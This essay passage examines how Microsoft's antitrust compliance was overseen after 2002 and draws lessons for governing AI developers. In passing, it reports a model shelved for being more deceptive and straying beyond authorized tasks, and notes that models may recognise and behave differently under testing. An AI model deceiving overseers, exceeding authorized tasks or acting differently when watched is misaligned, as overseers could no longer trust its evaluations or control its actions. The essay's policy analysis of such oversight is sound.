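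Microsoft's most practical measure was DealPoint, an internal system it introduced in its Windows division in April 2002. For every agreement, the lead businessperson and the lead lawyer each had to certify that the terms complied with the judgments. Each certificate covered one contract that an investigator could read, rather than everything a person did in a year, as an annual certificate does. It was also made while somebody could still change the terms.

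DealPoint is also the clearest sign of the legal department's growing role, since it put a lawyer's name on each Windows agreement. Brad Smith, who became general counsel in 2002, had promised in a Microsoft statement (2001) that people would judge the company "by our actions, not our words". In his memoir *Tools and Weapons* (2019), written with Carol Ann Browne, Smith recalls interviewing for the job with a single slide saying it was time to make peace. He is describing his own success, but Microsoft did later settle with many of its opponents.

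By 2017, Microsoft's general counsel was also its chief compliance officer, according to the company's description of its compliance programme, and reported to the chief executive and, on compliance matters, to the board's audit committee. This arrangement gives compliance a powerful sponsor, but it also means that the person who defends the company against accusations must look for evidence that they are true. Guyton's direct line to the outside directors had reduced that conflict.

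These figures measure effort, not whether the training changed how a salesperson in Germany treated a PC manufacturer. The complaint figures are more revealing. Between December 2002 and July 2003, Microsoft received seven complaints and ten inquiries through its website, and by the company's count only one concerned its duties. The Department of Justice had received 194 complaints about the settlement since January 2002 and classed 18 of them as substantive, most of which concerned protocol licensing. The periods differ, but firms with a serious grievance seem to have preferred to take it to the government.

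### Intel's rehearsals

*Playing by the Rules*, a 2001 Harvard Business Review article by David Yoffie and Mary Kwak, describes the antitrust programme that the chipmaker Intel built without a court order. Intel trained staff from top executives to sales representatives, as Microsoft later did, but it also tested them. Its lawyers searched employees' files without warning, as a government investigator might, and put executives through mock depositions in which they had to defend what they had written.

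A search can find a bad email even if its author has signed a certificate, so it produces evidence that a briefing cannot. Yoffie and Kwak credited Intel's compliance programme with helping the company avoid the kind of long litigation Microsoft faced. The Federal Trade Commission sued Intel in 1998, but the company settled before trial.

There are two reasons for caution about the article. Yoffie sat on Intel's board, so it is partly an insider's account. Intel's programme, although it tested people, also did not stop the company from paying manufacturers to delay or cancel products containing a rival's chips. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for conduct that included these payments and began in 2002, the year after the article appeared. European courts later threw out the larger part of the case, which concerned rebates, but upheld the finding on the payments.

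### Why the signatures missed the failure

By 2006 Microsoft's protocol documentation was so poor that the company had to rewrite it. By then, its officers and directors had been signing certificates for more than three years. They may well have signed honestly, since Kollar-Kotelly never found that Microsoft had broken the judgments wilfully and systematically.

Microsoft pointed out in its 2003 account that it could comply with the rule on uniform Windows licences "programmatically", by writing one contract and posting one price list, while the ban on retaliation depended on training and supervising people. The protocol licensing duty differed from both because it required Microsoft to produce something new, a description of its protocols that an outsider could use to build a working product. Executives who had been briefed on this duty would still not know from the briefing whether the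 description worked.

The 2003 report also shows how few people Microsoft had assigned to document its protocols. It had used more than 50 developers and managers and about 50 technical writers to document about 290 Windows interfaces. For more than 100 protocols, about ten technical writers worked for nine months and produced over 5,000 pages. An executive who saw the page count could reasonably have believed the work was finished. Only testing the documentation would have shown that it was not, and an executive who certifies "to my knowledge" has no duty to test it.

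The one early warning was a complaint on Microsoft's website about the range of protocols on offer. Microsoft replied that it would clarify the documentation for some of them, and the complainant said this was not enough. Only four companies had taken licences by July 2003, so few outsiders could find the faults. The plaintiffs do not seem to have grasped the scale of the problem either, because they were then pressing Microsoft mainly about licence terms and royalties.

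The compliance officer probably also had too little authority. The officer could brief executives, keep lists and forward complaints, but the judgment gave that person no control over engineers or budgets. Good documentation would help Microsoft's competitors, so product managers had little reason to volunteer staff for it.

### The Muglia order

A clause added to the final judgment in September 2006, quoted in the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006), required Microsoft to keep Robert Muglia, the senior vice president who ran its server and tools business, in charge of rewriting the documentation. Microsoft could replace him only if the court agreed that there was good cause, and it had to make him available to report to the judge at status conferences.

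The clause combined authority over staff, a defined task and personal accountability to the judge, which the compliance programme had kept separate. Muglia ran the business whose products used the protocols, so he could assign its engineers to the work. He was responsible for one task, whereas the certificates covered the whole judgment. He could also expect to explain any delay to Kollar-Kotelly in person, with the plaintiffs present. Microsoft had agreed to the clause, and without that consent a court might have hesitated to dictate how a company is managed.

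Muglia was still in charge in April 2011, when the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) recorded that the plaintiffs considered the documentation complete enough and good enough to let the judgments expire. In its part of the report, Microsoft said that more than 400 employees and temporary staff were involved in the work, including about 223 engineers and program managers. Some of that work also helped meet its European obligations.

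The order was only part of the reason for the progress. Over the same years, the Technical Committee was testing the documents, the European Commission was imposing fines, and the plaintiffs could ask for still more time. Naming a responsible executive did not bring a quick repair either, since the work took almost five years under Muglia. The safer conclusion is that the certificates had not moved engineers onto the problem, and that engineers were put to work on it once an executive who controlled them had to answer for the result. A regulator could use the same kind of order on an AI developer that had, for instance, repeatedly failed to secure its models against theft. The order should name the executive who runs the computing systems, because a head of policy could only pass it on.

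### Internal safety governance at AI developers

Frontier developers already have versions of most of these compliance measures, many of them adopted voluntarily. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay a model's release. Microsoft's compliance committee could order further inquiries, but no judgment gave it a veto over a new version of Windows. But a court order set the rule for who could serve on Microsoft's committee, while OpenAI created its committee voluntarily. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general now give its committee some outside backing.

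Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the October 2024 version, this officer decided together with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, which made the position closer to Muglia's than to Dadoun's. Staff could also report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories to divide the work, with a board-level body overseeing the risks, named managers responsible for them, and somebody else checking. Without a separate check, the people who want to release a model would also judge whether it was ready.

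AI law has moved furthest beyond the Microsoft judgments in protecting whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and present the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

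The difference matters because rival software firms could discover for themselves that Microsoft's documentation did not work, but an AI developer's own employees may be the only people who know if it skips a test or leaves out a bad result. SB 53 mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, though, so an engineer on another team who notices a failure may have less protection.

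Internal safety tests led OpenAI in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

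This is better evidence than any number of training sessions, because the company gave up something it wanted. Microsoft's compliance reports from 2003 and 2011 describe no comparable sacrifice. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A check that can delay a launch by a few weeks might be dropped if keeping it meant falling a year behind a rival. The evidence about the failed tests also comes from OpenAI and press reports, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the standard the model fell, or whether earlier models had passed narrowly. Opinion inside the company was divided. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it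 slowed down when it needed to.

### What a signature could prove about a model

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required an AI developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it. SB 53 requires no such signature, though it does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

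If a law revived the idea, much would depend on what the executive had to sign. "Our models are safe" would be worthless, because the signer could believe it sincerely and be wrong. The draft commitment in the previous section, with its fixed tests and safeguards, would support something narrower, again with invented figures:

> I have read the results of every Annex A test that we ran on model M-7 between 1 and 20 March. The highest score was 14%. The Annex B safeguards were running throughout the outside tester's 200 hours of testing. I know of no other run of these tests on this model, and the team leaders named below have confirmed this to me in writing.

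An investigator could compare each sentence with the developer's computer logs. If the logs showed an eleventh test run that scored 31%, either the executive or a team leader lied, and the written confirmations would help to show which. Companies under government settlements already work this way. NYU's *Meeting (and Not Breaching) DOJ And SEC Corporate Settlement Agreements* recommends an "evidence-based sub-certification waterfall", in which managers sign for their own areas before the executive signs for the whole, and internal audit or an independent third party then checks the result. Microsoft's officers signed only to their own knowledge, so they could sign without questioning their staff, but requiring written confirmations from staff would make officers ask.

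Even a truthful certificate of this kind would not establish how capable the model is. It would show that the model scored 14% on certain tests under certain conditions, but a user with better tools or cleverer instructions might get more out of it. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. Company accounts are easier to certify. American chief executives have certified theirs since 2002, but they rely on accounting standards and a system of outside auditing that took decades to develop, and the figures they certify do not change because someone is measuring them.

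The timing of the signatures would also have to change. Microsoft's executives signed once a year, which suited an order whose text hardly changed. An AI developer may release several models in a year and alter each of them after release. Its executives would therefore need to sign for each version before anyone used it, much as Microsoft's lawyers signed for each contract in DealPoint.

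## How oversight changed engineering at Microsoft

Page and Childers note that Microsoft had never formally documented the protocols that the 2002 judgments required it to license, even for its own engineers. This had caused little trouble, because Microsoft wrote both the PC and server software and could test one against the other. Outsiders needed a written description, but some of the engineers who could have supplied one had moved to other work or left the company.

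### Who did the work

In July 2003 ten people were working on the documentation. The number rose to 83 in March 2006, 210 in May 2006, about 350 in June 2007, 630 in January 2008 and 750 in June 2008, then fell to a little over 400 by April 2011. The mix of skills also changed, according to Microsoft's sections of the status reports that the Department of Justice filed with the court.

| | May 2006 | June 2007 | April 2011 |
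|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and program managers from product teams | More than 150 | About 150 | About 223 |
| Writers, editors and production staff | 55 | More than 65 | About 90 |
| Software testers | None listed | About 115 | About 101 |
| Total | More than 210 | About 350 | More than 400 |

Ten writers could not work out how Windows worked from its code, so by 2006 Microsoft was using the engineers who built the products. Most of the growth over the next year came from testers, many of them contractors. Grieskamp (2008), in *Model-Based Quality Assurance of Microsoft Protocol Documentation*, counted about 280 contract staff writing testing software that April, while about 50 Microsoft employees managed and equipped them. Contract testers therefore probably made up much of the peak of 750 people.

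These figures overstate the effort in one respect, because they count anyone who worked on the documentation even part of the time. In 2011 Microsoft explained that an engineer might spend most of one month on it and none of the next. Microsoft also did much of the work to comply with the European Commission's order as well as the American judgment.

### Checking documents against Windows

Microsoft first tried to check its documents by recording network traffic. It built protocol parsers, programs that show an engineer each message passing between two computers and the parts of that message. By May 2006, 40 people in Redmond and China were working on the parsers and the network-monitoring program that used them. But a recording contains only the messages that computers happened to send. The Department of Justice reported that the Technical Committee had analysed traffic from Microsoft's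 test labs in India and Redmond and found that the recordings covered the protocols poorly. Microsoft had already scaled back a more ambitious version of the plan, called Project Troika, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly later cited that project's failures as evidence that the company had committed too few resources.

*Microsoft's Protocol Documentation Program* describes what came next. It was written by Wolfgang Grieskamp and Nico Kicillof, lead engineers on the project, and Bob Binder, a consultant who reviewed the testers' work. Several people, including some on the Technical Committee, suggested model-based testing, in which engineers write a model of how a system should behave and a program generates tests from the model. Microsoft's research division had been experimenting with the method since 2002 and had built a tool for it, Spec Explorer, but it was still a prototype that crashed.

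Each check began with a person picking out every statement in a document about what a computer must do. An average protocol had many hundreds of these statements, and some had thousands. Testers numbered them in a table and wrote a model made up of rules, for instance that a server receiving message A should update its records in a certain way and reply with message B. A tool called Spec Explorer followed the rules through possible sequences of messages and produced tests, each with its expected responses. The testers then ran the tests on a real Windows server.

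Suppose a document said that a server must return error code 5 when asked for a locked file. The test would lock a file, request it and check the reply. If Windows returned error code 7, Microsoft would correct the document. Engineers normally correct the software when it departs from its specification, but these versions of Windows were already running on customers' machines, so the documents had to match what Windows did, even if that behavior was a mistake.

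A model can generate far more sequences than anyone could run, so testers had to cut the model into slices, and each cut could leave a requirement untested. To limit that risk, the tools linked each test to the numbered statement it was based on and reported any statements that no test covered.

Microsoft had to train hundreds of contractors in India and China, who took nearly a month on average to become productive. Grieskamp reports that model-based testing reduced effort by 42% compared with the traditional methods used on the same project. He helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but his figure includes the time spent on training.

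Microsoft also let outside companies run the tests on their own servers at "plug-fests", events where firms check whether their products work together. Eighteen people from four licensees attended the file-server event in spring 2007, along with seven Technical Committee staff. From August 2006, licensees could also use a free interoperability lab where Microsoft's engineers helped them find faults. Only one of the licensees that replied to a survey by California in 2007 had used the lab.

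Testing Microsoft's existing technical documents could not reveal that others were missing. Early in 2007 Microsoft audited its source code and found protocols it had overlooked and others it had added to the next version of its server software. It extended the schedule by almost two months. The Technical Committee then hired one consulting firm to review the audit and another to write programs that would search the Windows source code independently. The first firm's report led Microsoft to train its staff further, and the second firm found parts of protocols that the audit had missed, according to Page and Childers. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it relied on a developer's own list of its models, because a model missing from the list would never be tested.

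Microsoft told the court in May 2006 that it was making writing the documentation part of developing each new version of Windows. In December 2008, ten months before Windows 7 went on sale, it delivered 30 new documents and 87 updated ones to the Technical Committee, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Feds Slog Through Windows 7 Documentation* (2009). The clearest sign that a habit formed under the court order had spread comes from Grieskamp and colleagues, who report that Microsoft went on to test the documents for Office, SharePoint, SQL Server and Exchange in much the same way, although the American protocol licensing duty did not cover those products.

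### Designing Windows Vista

The judgments also affected what users saw on screen. The Technical Committee tested early builds of Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, and of the browser Internet Explorer 7, so the plaintiffs could object while the code was still easy to change. They studied the browser's new search box months before the public could try it. The choice of search engine for people upgrading from the previous version was sensitive. Microsoft kept whatever default the user or PC manufacturer had chosen and used its own MSN Search only if there was none, which the plaintiffs accepted.

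They also received a complaint that Vista gave PC manufacturers too little freedom to customize what buyers saw when they first switched on a machine. Microsoft gave all manufacturers more freedom before the investigation finished.

Google's complaint about desktop search was harder to settle. Vista indexed the files on a PC and put search boxes throughout the system, so users could find a file by typing a word from it. Google, which had a competing product, argued that Vista's search was a new kind of middleware, which would mean Microsoft had to let manufacturers and users replace it. Microsoft considered the complaint baseless.

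The plaintiffs could not agree on whether the judgments applied. To count as new middleware, a feature had to be one that Microsoft first distributed after November 2002. Earlier versions of Windows could search for files too, but Vista's search was faster and covered more types of file. Some of the plaintiffs regarded this as an upgrade and others as a new function. They negotiated a remedy without settling the point, the Department of Justice reported in June 2007:

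- Users and manufacturers could choose a default desktop search program, as they already could for browsers.
- Windows would open that program whenever it launched a new window of search results. The search boxes inside existing windows would still show Microsoft's results, with a link to the chosen program.
- Microsoft would tell manufacturers, users and software companies that its index gave way to other programs when they needed computing power, and would give rival search companies technical advice on avoiding slowdowns.

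Microsoft promised to make these changes in the first major update to Vista, which it released in early 2008. Google did not get a full replacement of Microsoft's search, but it got the changes within about a year of Vista's launch and without a trial.

By mid-2007, Microsoft staff were meeting the Technical Committee every week, and the company reported that it was working through the changes the committee requested whether or not the judgments required them. eWeek reported that Microsoft had worked closely with both the Justice Department and the European Commission on Vista, but that its dealings with the Commission had become rocky shortly before the release. Microsoft (2008) said in a January statement that it had built Vista in compliance with the American rules. It still had to alter Vista after release, so the early tests had not prevented every dispute.

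### Two sets of voluntary principles

In July 2006, with most of the judgments due to expire the following year, Microsoft published twelve Windows Principles that it promised to follow after they expired. Manufacturers and users would be free to install and promote any operating system, application or web service on a Windows PC, according to Internet News' *The Microsoft Pledge of Compliance?*. Microsoft would also design Windows so that manufacturers and users could make another company's browser or media player the default.

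In June 2007 the plaintiffs told the court that Microsoft could fully honour this promise only by taking over the methods and tests that the Technical Committee had developed in five years of examining Windows. Discussions about the transfer had begun. Tests make a principle such as "freedom of choice" easier for engineers to apply to a new build of Windows. For example, a test can install a rival browser and check whether links open in it.

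The Interoperability Principles of February 2008 had a more immediate effect. Microsoft had previously required a licence for its protocol documentation, but now put it on its website, free to anyone. Outsiders had downloaded parts of it more than 146,000 times by June 2008 and documents from it more than 574,000 times by April 2011. The downloads do not prove that anyone built a product, but many more people could now look for mistakes in the documentation.

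Microsoft called both sets of principles voluntary, but it was under pressure each time. The European Commission had opened two new investigations a month before the 2008 announcement and imposed its €899 million fine six days after it. In response to the announcement, the Commission noted that Microsoft had made at least four similar statements before. When it settled the browser case in December 2009, Microsoft (2009) publicly undertook to provide technical documentation for Windows, Office, Exchange and SharePoint. The change in practice was still real, but it is hard to know what Microsoft would have done without outside pressure.

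### Did oversight distract or slow Microsoft?

Bill Gates has blamed the antitrust case for Microsoft's failure in mobile phones. Pressman (2019), in *Why Google Won’t End Up Like Microsoft*, quotes him as saying that the company was distracted during the trial and "didn't assign the best people to do the work". In November 2019 he told a New York Times conference that without the case people would be using Windows Mobile instead of Google's Android (Android Authority, *Windows Mobile would have defeated Android if not for antitrust case*, 2019). He also blamed himself, saying that he "screwed that up because of the distraction" and that Microsoft had been a few months late for a Motorola device (Windows Central, *Bill Gates says 'you would be using Windows Mobile'*).

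The dates don't fit this explanation well. The trial ended in June 1999, and Microsoft settled with the Justice Department in November 2001. Google bought Android in 2005, Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Gates may have been thinking of all the cases, including the European one.

The staffing figures also make it unlikely that compliance work took the engineers the phone business needed. Microsoft had ten people working on the documentation in 2003 and only 83 in early 2006. The number peaked at 750 in June 2008, when the iPhone had already been on sale for a year. Many of the 750 were contractors, and together they were equal to less than 1% of Microsoft's workforce of about 91,000.

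The litigation could still have distracted Microsoft's executives, and Gates knows best how much it distracted him. But Steve Ballmer had replaced him as chief executive in January 2000, and Gates has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which Microsoft nearly won.

Steven Sinofsky, who ran the development of Office and moved to Windows in 2006, saw the effects on engineers more closely. In "063. Managing the Antitrust Verdict," a chapter of his online memoir *Hardcore Software*, he argues that by far the biggest difficulty came from outside work rather than from the remedies. Relatives challenged engineers about the company at holiday dinners, and he had to defend it by phone to the parents of students he was trying to recruit. But he writes that the real challenge in his years on Windows was cultural. He wanted engineers to do what was best for customers and stop "pre-judging every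 action through a legal process" in which they had little expertise.

One reader of Hardcore Software, for example, recalled in a comment sitting through hours of legal review for a single Windows 7 API because it "somehow triggered aspects of the consent decree". When asked which API it was, the commenter could barely remember, but thought it helped direct connections between computers survive an interruption. One undated, anonymous memory is weak evidence, but it shows how oversight could slow engineers without anyone forbidding anything, if the engineers waited for lawyers to answer a question they didn't understand.

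Vista's delay, often taken as a sign of Microsoft's decline, had more direct causes in security work and a restart of the project, neither of which a court had ordered. Vista reached consumers more than five years after Windows XP. In early 2002 Microsoft stopped most Windows development for about two months to train engineers in security and search for flaws, and it later moved people off Vista to work on a security update for XP. In July 2004 Jim Allchin, who ran Windows, told Gates that the new version, then called Longhorn, was "not going to work" because it was too complex, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Webster (2005) excerpted. Microsoft then restarted much of the project from a different code base.

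Windows 7 is better evidence against the idea that oversight crippled Microsoft's engineers. Under Sinofsky, the company finished it less than three years after Vista, and reviewers liked it much more than its predecessor. The judgments were still in force, and the documentation staff was far larger than it had been for most of Vista's development. The main changes were in leadership and planning. Legal review probably slowed engineers somewhat and perhaps made them less bold, but a well-managed team could still produce a successful product under it.

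### What other companies learned about writing things down

Microsoft lost in court partly because of its own emails and memos, such as the one about killing cross-platform Java. Other companies could conclude from this that they should behave better, or that their employees should put less in writing. Google is the best-documented example of a company that drew the second conclusion.

In its 2020 complaint against Google over internet search, the Justice Department quoted the company's chief economist warning that staff should avoid phrases like "cutting off the air supply". A witness at the Microsoft trial had attributed that phrase to a Microsoft executive talking about Netscape. According to the complaint, Google also told employees not to write that the company would "crush" or "kill" competition, or that it had "market power".

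Google also set its internal chat system to delete many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. It left this setting in place after the search lawsuit began, despite its legal duty to preserve evidence. It changed the setting only in February 2023, when the plaintiffs were asking the court to punish Google. Employees had learned to copy lawyers into business messages so that the company could claim the messages were confidential legal advice.

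Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, linked these habits to the earlier case. He noted that the evidence contained none of the blunt messages that had hurt Microsoft, and concluded that Google had learned from such cases and trained its staff well. He imposed no sanction for the deleted chats, because a sanction would not have changed his findings. In 2023, in a separate lawsuit by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google.

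Some advice on wording is harmless. An engineer who boasts of "killing" a rival may mean only that the new product is faster, and a company can reasonably ask the engineer to say that instead. Automatic deletion does more damage because it removes accurate messages along with careless ones. Google still lost its case because its contracts and payments were on record, but overseers of an AI developer might not have similar records to rely on.

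### Candour and delay at AI developers

A regulator who reads only a developer's test scores would not learn that a tester thought the test too easy, or that a team had tried several versions and reported the best. An employee might mention either in a chat with a colleague, but a cautious lawyer would advise against writing it down. If developers respond to safety laws as Google responded to the Microsoft trial, their records will be tidier, but overseers and the developers' own managers will learn less from them.

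One answer is for an AI developer's systems to log every evaluation run automatically, with its settings and results, and prevent staff from deleting the log. Microsoft's documentation tests similarly did not depend on anyone's honesty about the quality of the documents, because they checked whether Windows behaved as the documents described. An automatic log would expose the unreported attempts, but not the doubts about the test.

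To preserve a record of employees' doubts, a law could require developers to keep the messages of employees who test models or approve their release, and could penalize deletion without proof of what the messages contained. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from the documents they publish, but it has no similar rule for chats. Employees who know that a regulator may read their messages can still avoid a retention rule by talking in person.

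Aviation offers one way to reduce the incentive for silence. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator does not use those reports to punish them unless they involve accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly prevent anyone from using an employee's candid warning as proof of the company's guilt. The protection should not extend to the underlying facts. If a model failed a test, the regulator must still be able to act on the failure, and the company should not be able to hide it by copying a lawyer into the discussion.

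Complaints about delay will be as hard to assess as they were at Microsoft. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The time Microsoft lost to legal review was an unwanted side effect, but a safety check is supposed to delay a model that fails it. A developer may also want to exaggerate the delay, either to show how careful it is or to argue against further rules.

Microsoft never published how many hours its engineers spent in legal review or how many design changes resulted, so Gates's regrets and the Windows 7 anecdote are hard to assess. AI developers could keep such a count from the start, recording how long each check delayed a release, what it found and what the company changed. A three-week check would be easy to defend if it uncovered a way around the model's safeguards. If a check took three weeks on every release and never led to a change, the developer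 would have good grounds for asking the regulator to shorten it, provided outsiders could confirm that it could find faults.

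## Appointing outside technical experts and giving them access

The three members of the Technical Committee could read Windows source code, question any Microsoft employee and work from an office on the company's campus. They could not talk to the press, testify in court or order Microsoft to change anything. The 2002 judgment also let the plaintiffs' staff inspect source code and interview employees. Most of those staff were lawyers and economists who would have struggled to judge what an engineer told them, so the committee provided the technical expertise they lacked.

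### Choosing and paying the members

The settlement text from the U.S. Department of Justice gave each side seven days to choose one member of the three-person technical committee. Those two then chose the third, and the judge would step in if they could not agree. A side could object to the other's choice only if the person lacked expertise in software design and programming or had a conflict of interest. Neither side could therefore block someone for being too critical of Microsoft or too sympathetic to it.

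The plaintiffs chose Harry Saal, whose company Network General had built a leading tool for recording and decoding network traffic. Microsoft chose Franklin Fite, and Saal and Fite picked Edward Stritter, a microprocessor designer. Saal's background was useful because the hardest work concerned the messages that PCs and servers exchange.

Nobody could join the technical committee who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year, or who had served as an expert in this or any other case involving Microsoft. Members also could not work for Microsoft or its competitors for two years after leaving. These rules excluded much of the software industry, so the job best suited people late in their careers. The two sides could agree to waive them.

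Members served 30-month terms, two of which would cover the judgment's original five years. When the first term ended, the side that had picked a member could replace that person without giving a reason, so members had some incentive to keep that side satisfied. During a term, only the Justice Department could decide that a member had failed to do the job, but the side that had picked the member still chose the replacement.

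Microsoft paid for the committee's members, staff and consultants, but the plaintiffs approved the fees and the hiring. To challenge a bill, Microsoft had to prove to the judge that the expense was unreasonable, and it would normally have to pay the committee's legal costs even if it won. A company can easily slow a monitor down by arguing about money, and these rules made such disputes expensive for Microsoft.

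The judgment did not cap the committee's staff or budget, and the committee hired staff and outside firms to support its three members. Its staffing rose and fell with the workload, according to *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

### Access without authority

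Microsoft had to give the committee a permanent office at its Redmond headquarters and space at any other site the committee named. On reasonable notice, members could copy any document that Microsoft's staff held, use any system the staff could use, enter any building and have employees compile data for them. Members could interview employees, who could bring a lawyer, without interference from Microsoft. The committee could also "study, interrogate and interact with" the source code under a confidentiality agreement.

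Having an office near the engineers probably mattered as much as the legal rights. Someone who works nearby can ask a small question without sending a formal request, and may hear about a new feature before anyone has to report it.

The committee reported to the plaintiffs in writing every six months and had to tell them immediately if it suspected a breach. When an outsider complained, the committee investigated and met Microsoft's compliance officer at least once. If it found the complaint justified, it proposed a cure. Microsoft could refuse, and the plaintiffs would have had to go to the judge. The judgment made the committee's findings and documents inadmissible in enforcement proceedings and barred its members from testifying about the judgment in any court.

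This rule barred the people who knew most from testifying, but engineers are more willing to admit a fault to someone who cannot become a witness against their employer. Because of the rule, the plaintiffs would have had to collect the evidence again if they had asked the court to hold Microsoft in contempt, which they never did.

Judge Kollar-Kotelly still learned a good deal about the committee's work from the plaintiffs' status reports. She praised the committee and drew on its experience when she extended the judgments in 2008. Arnao and colleagues call its role indispensable because it turned the judgment's broad language into measurable benchmarks. They have a reason to emphasize its success, since they want the Google committee to have similar powers, but the documentation tests support their assessment.

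The committee was not neutral, however. It reported to the plaintiffs, the Justice Department signed its contracts, and its members could not publicly correct the plaintiffs if they disagreed with a status report. Microsoft's main protection was its right to name one member.

The states that refused to settle had wanted a special master instead, a court-appointed official who could hear disputes and report findings to the judge. Kollar-Kotelly rejected the proposal. In 1998, the appeals court had removed Lawrence Lessig from such a post because Judge Jackson had given him work that belonged to a judge. A committee that only advised the plaintiffs avoided this problem because the court still made every binding decision.

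The committee's partiality mattered less for factual checks than for questions of interpretation. When its staff checked whether a document matched Windows, it made little difference who paid them. But the dispute over Vista's desktop search was about the meaning of "middleware", and engineers working for one side had no special authority on that point.

### The European trustee

The European Commission's 2004 decision called for a similar expert. Microsoft would propose candidates, and the Commission would choose one as monitoring trustee. The trustee could demand documents and source code, question employees and enter Microsoft's premises, at the company's expense. In October 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, from Microsoft's list.

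The Court of First Instance annulled this arrangement in 2007. It accepted that the Commission could hire an outside expert for advice, but the trustee was to act independently, with no end date, and use investigative powers that the law had given only to the Commission. The judges found no provision that let the Commission hand those powers to a private person or make Microsoft pay for the trustee.

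Kollar-Kotelly could approve almost the same arrangement in the United States because Microsoft had consented to it. The European Commission had acted without Microsoft's consent, under a regulation that did not provide for such an expert.

A legislature can grant the missing power, as the EU has done for AI. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and lets it demand access to the model, including source code. A developer could still challenge how the Commission used these powers, but could hardly argue that it lacked them.

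### The missing choice screen

The browser commitments of December 2009 had no trustee at all, and the Commission relied on Microsoft's own reports.

From March 2010, Microsoft's update service sent the choice screen to PCs in Europe on which Internet Explorer was the default browser. Outsiders found a fault almost immediately. Rob Weir, an engineer at IBM, showed that the code meant to put the leading browsers in random order did not do so, and Microsoft corrected it. Weir needed no special access, since anyone could load the page repeatedly and count how often each browser appeared in each position.

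The next fault, which was harder to see, began in February 2011, when Microsoft released Service Pack 1, a bundle of updates for Windows 7. Microsoft's software checked which version of Windows a PC was running before sending the choice screen, and the engineers forgot to add the new version to that check. New PCs that came with Service Pack 1 therefore never received the screen, but other PCs still did, so the system appeared to work. When Microsoft filed its compliance report in December 2011, it believed, by its own account, that every relevant PC was getting the screen.

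Rival companies told the Commission about the problem in mid-2012. Microsoft produced a fix within days, apologized in July for what it called a technical error, and offered to keep showing the screen for an extra 15 months. It first estimated that the error affected about 28 million PCs. The Commission concluded that about 15 million users had missed the screen between May 2011 and July 2012, and it fined Microsoft in March 2013. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, acknowledged that the Commission may have been naive to let Microsoft monitor itself.

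The rivals had noticed because they had something to lose and could see their own downloads falling, a signal the Commission did not have. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that it had missed out on six to nine million downloads, though it had an interest in a high figure.

A trustee could have found the fault by buying a new PC and switching it on. A trustee who only read Microsoft's reports would also have missed it. The Commission needed someone responsible for testing each new version of Windows, but nobody had been assigned to do it.

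An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it releases a new version of a model, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests does not recognize the new version's name. The filter would still work for older versions, so the developer could sincerely describe it as active in its annual report. No rival would lose sales, so probably nobody outside the company would complain. To catch this, an outside expert would have to test the filter on every release.

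### The committee overseeing Google search

In December 2025 Judge Mehta, who had ruled against Google in the search case, created a five-member Technical Committee, a successor to the one in the Microsoft case. The committee helps carry out his order that Google share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with "qualified competitors", and let them show its search results for a limited time while they build their own technology. According to the extracts in *Antitrust Fall 2025* (Picker, 2025), the provisions on the committee took effect immediately, and the rest of the judgment took effect 60 days later.

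The judgment also covers generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that chatbots had become a threat to search engines since the original trial, and that Google might use its dominance in search to dominate generative AI too. The plaintiffs wanted to include any product that uses generative AI. Judge Mehta thought this would cover countless products unrelated to search, so he limited the definition to products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. Google had proposed narrower terms that might have left out some of its own AI products.

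This committee has a larger role than Microsoft's had, because it helps write the rules as well as monitor the company. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), it recommends, among other things, how often Google must hand over data, what the licences should say and which companies qualify. Google may object to any recommendation and be heard by the judge.

Companies that want the data must also let the committee regularly audit their security and privacy. Mehta named OpenAI as one of the firms that could easily show each year that they still meant to compete. If OpenAI takes part, court-appointed experts will audit a frontier AI developer, though only on how it protects the data it gets from Google.

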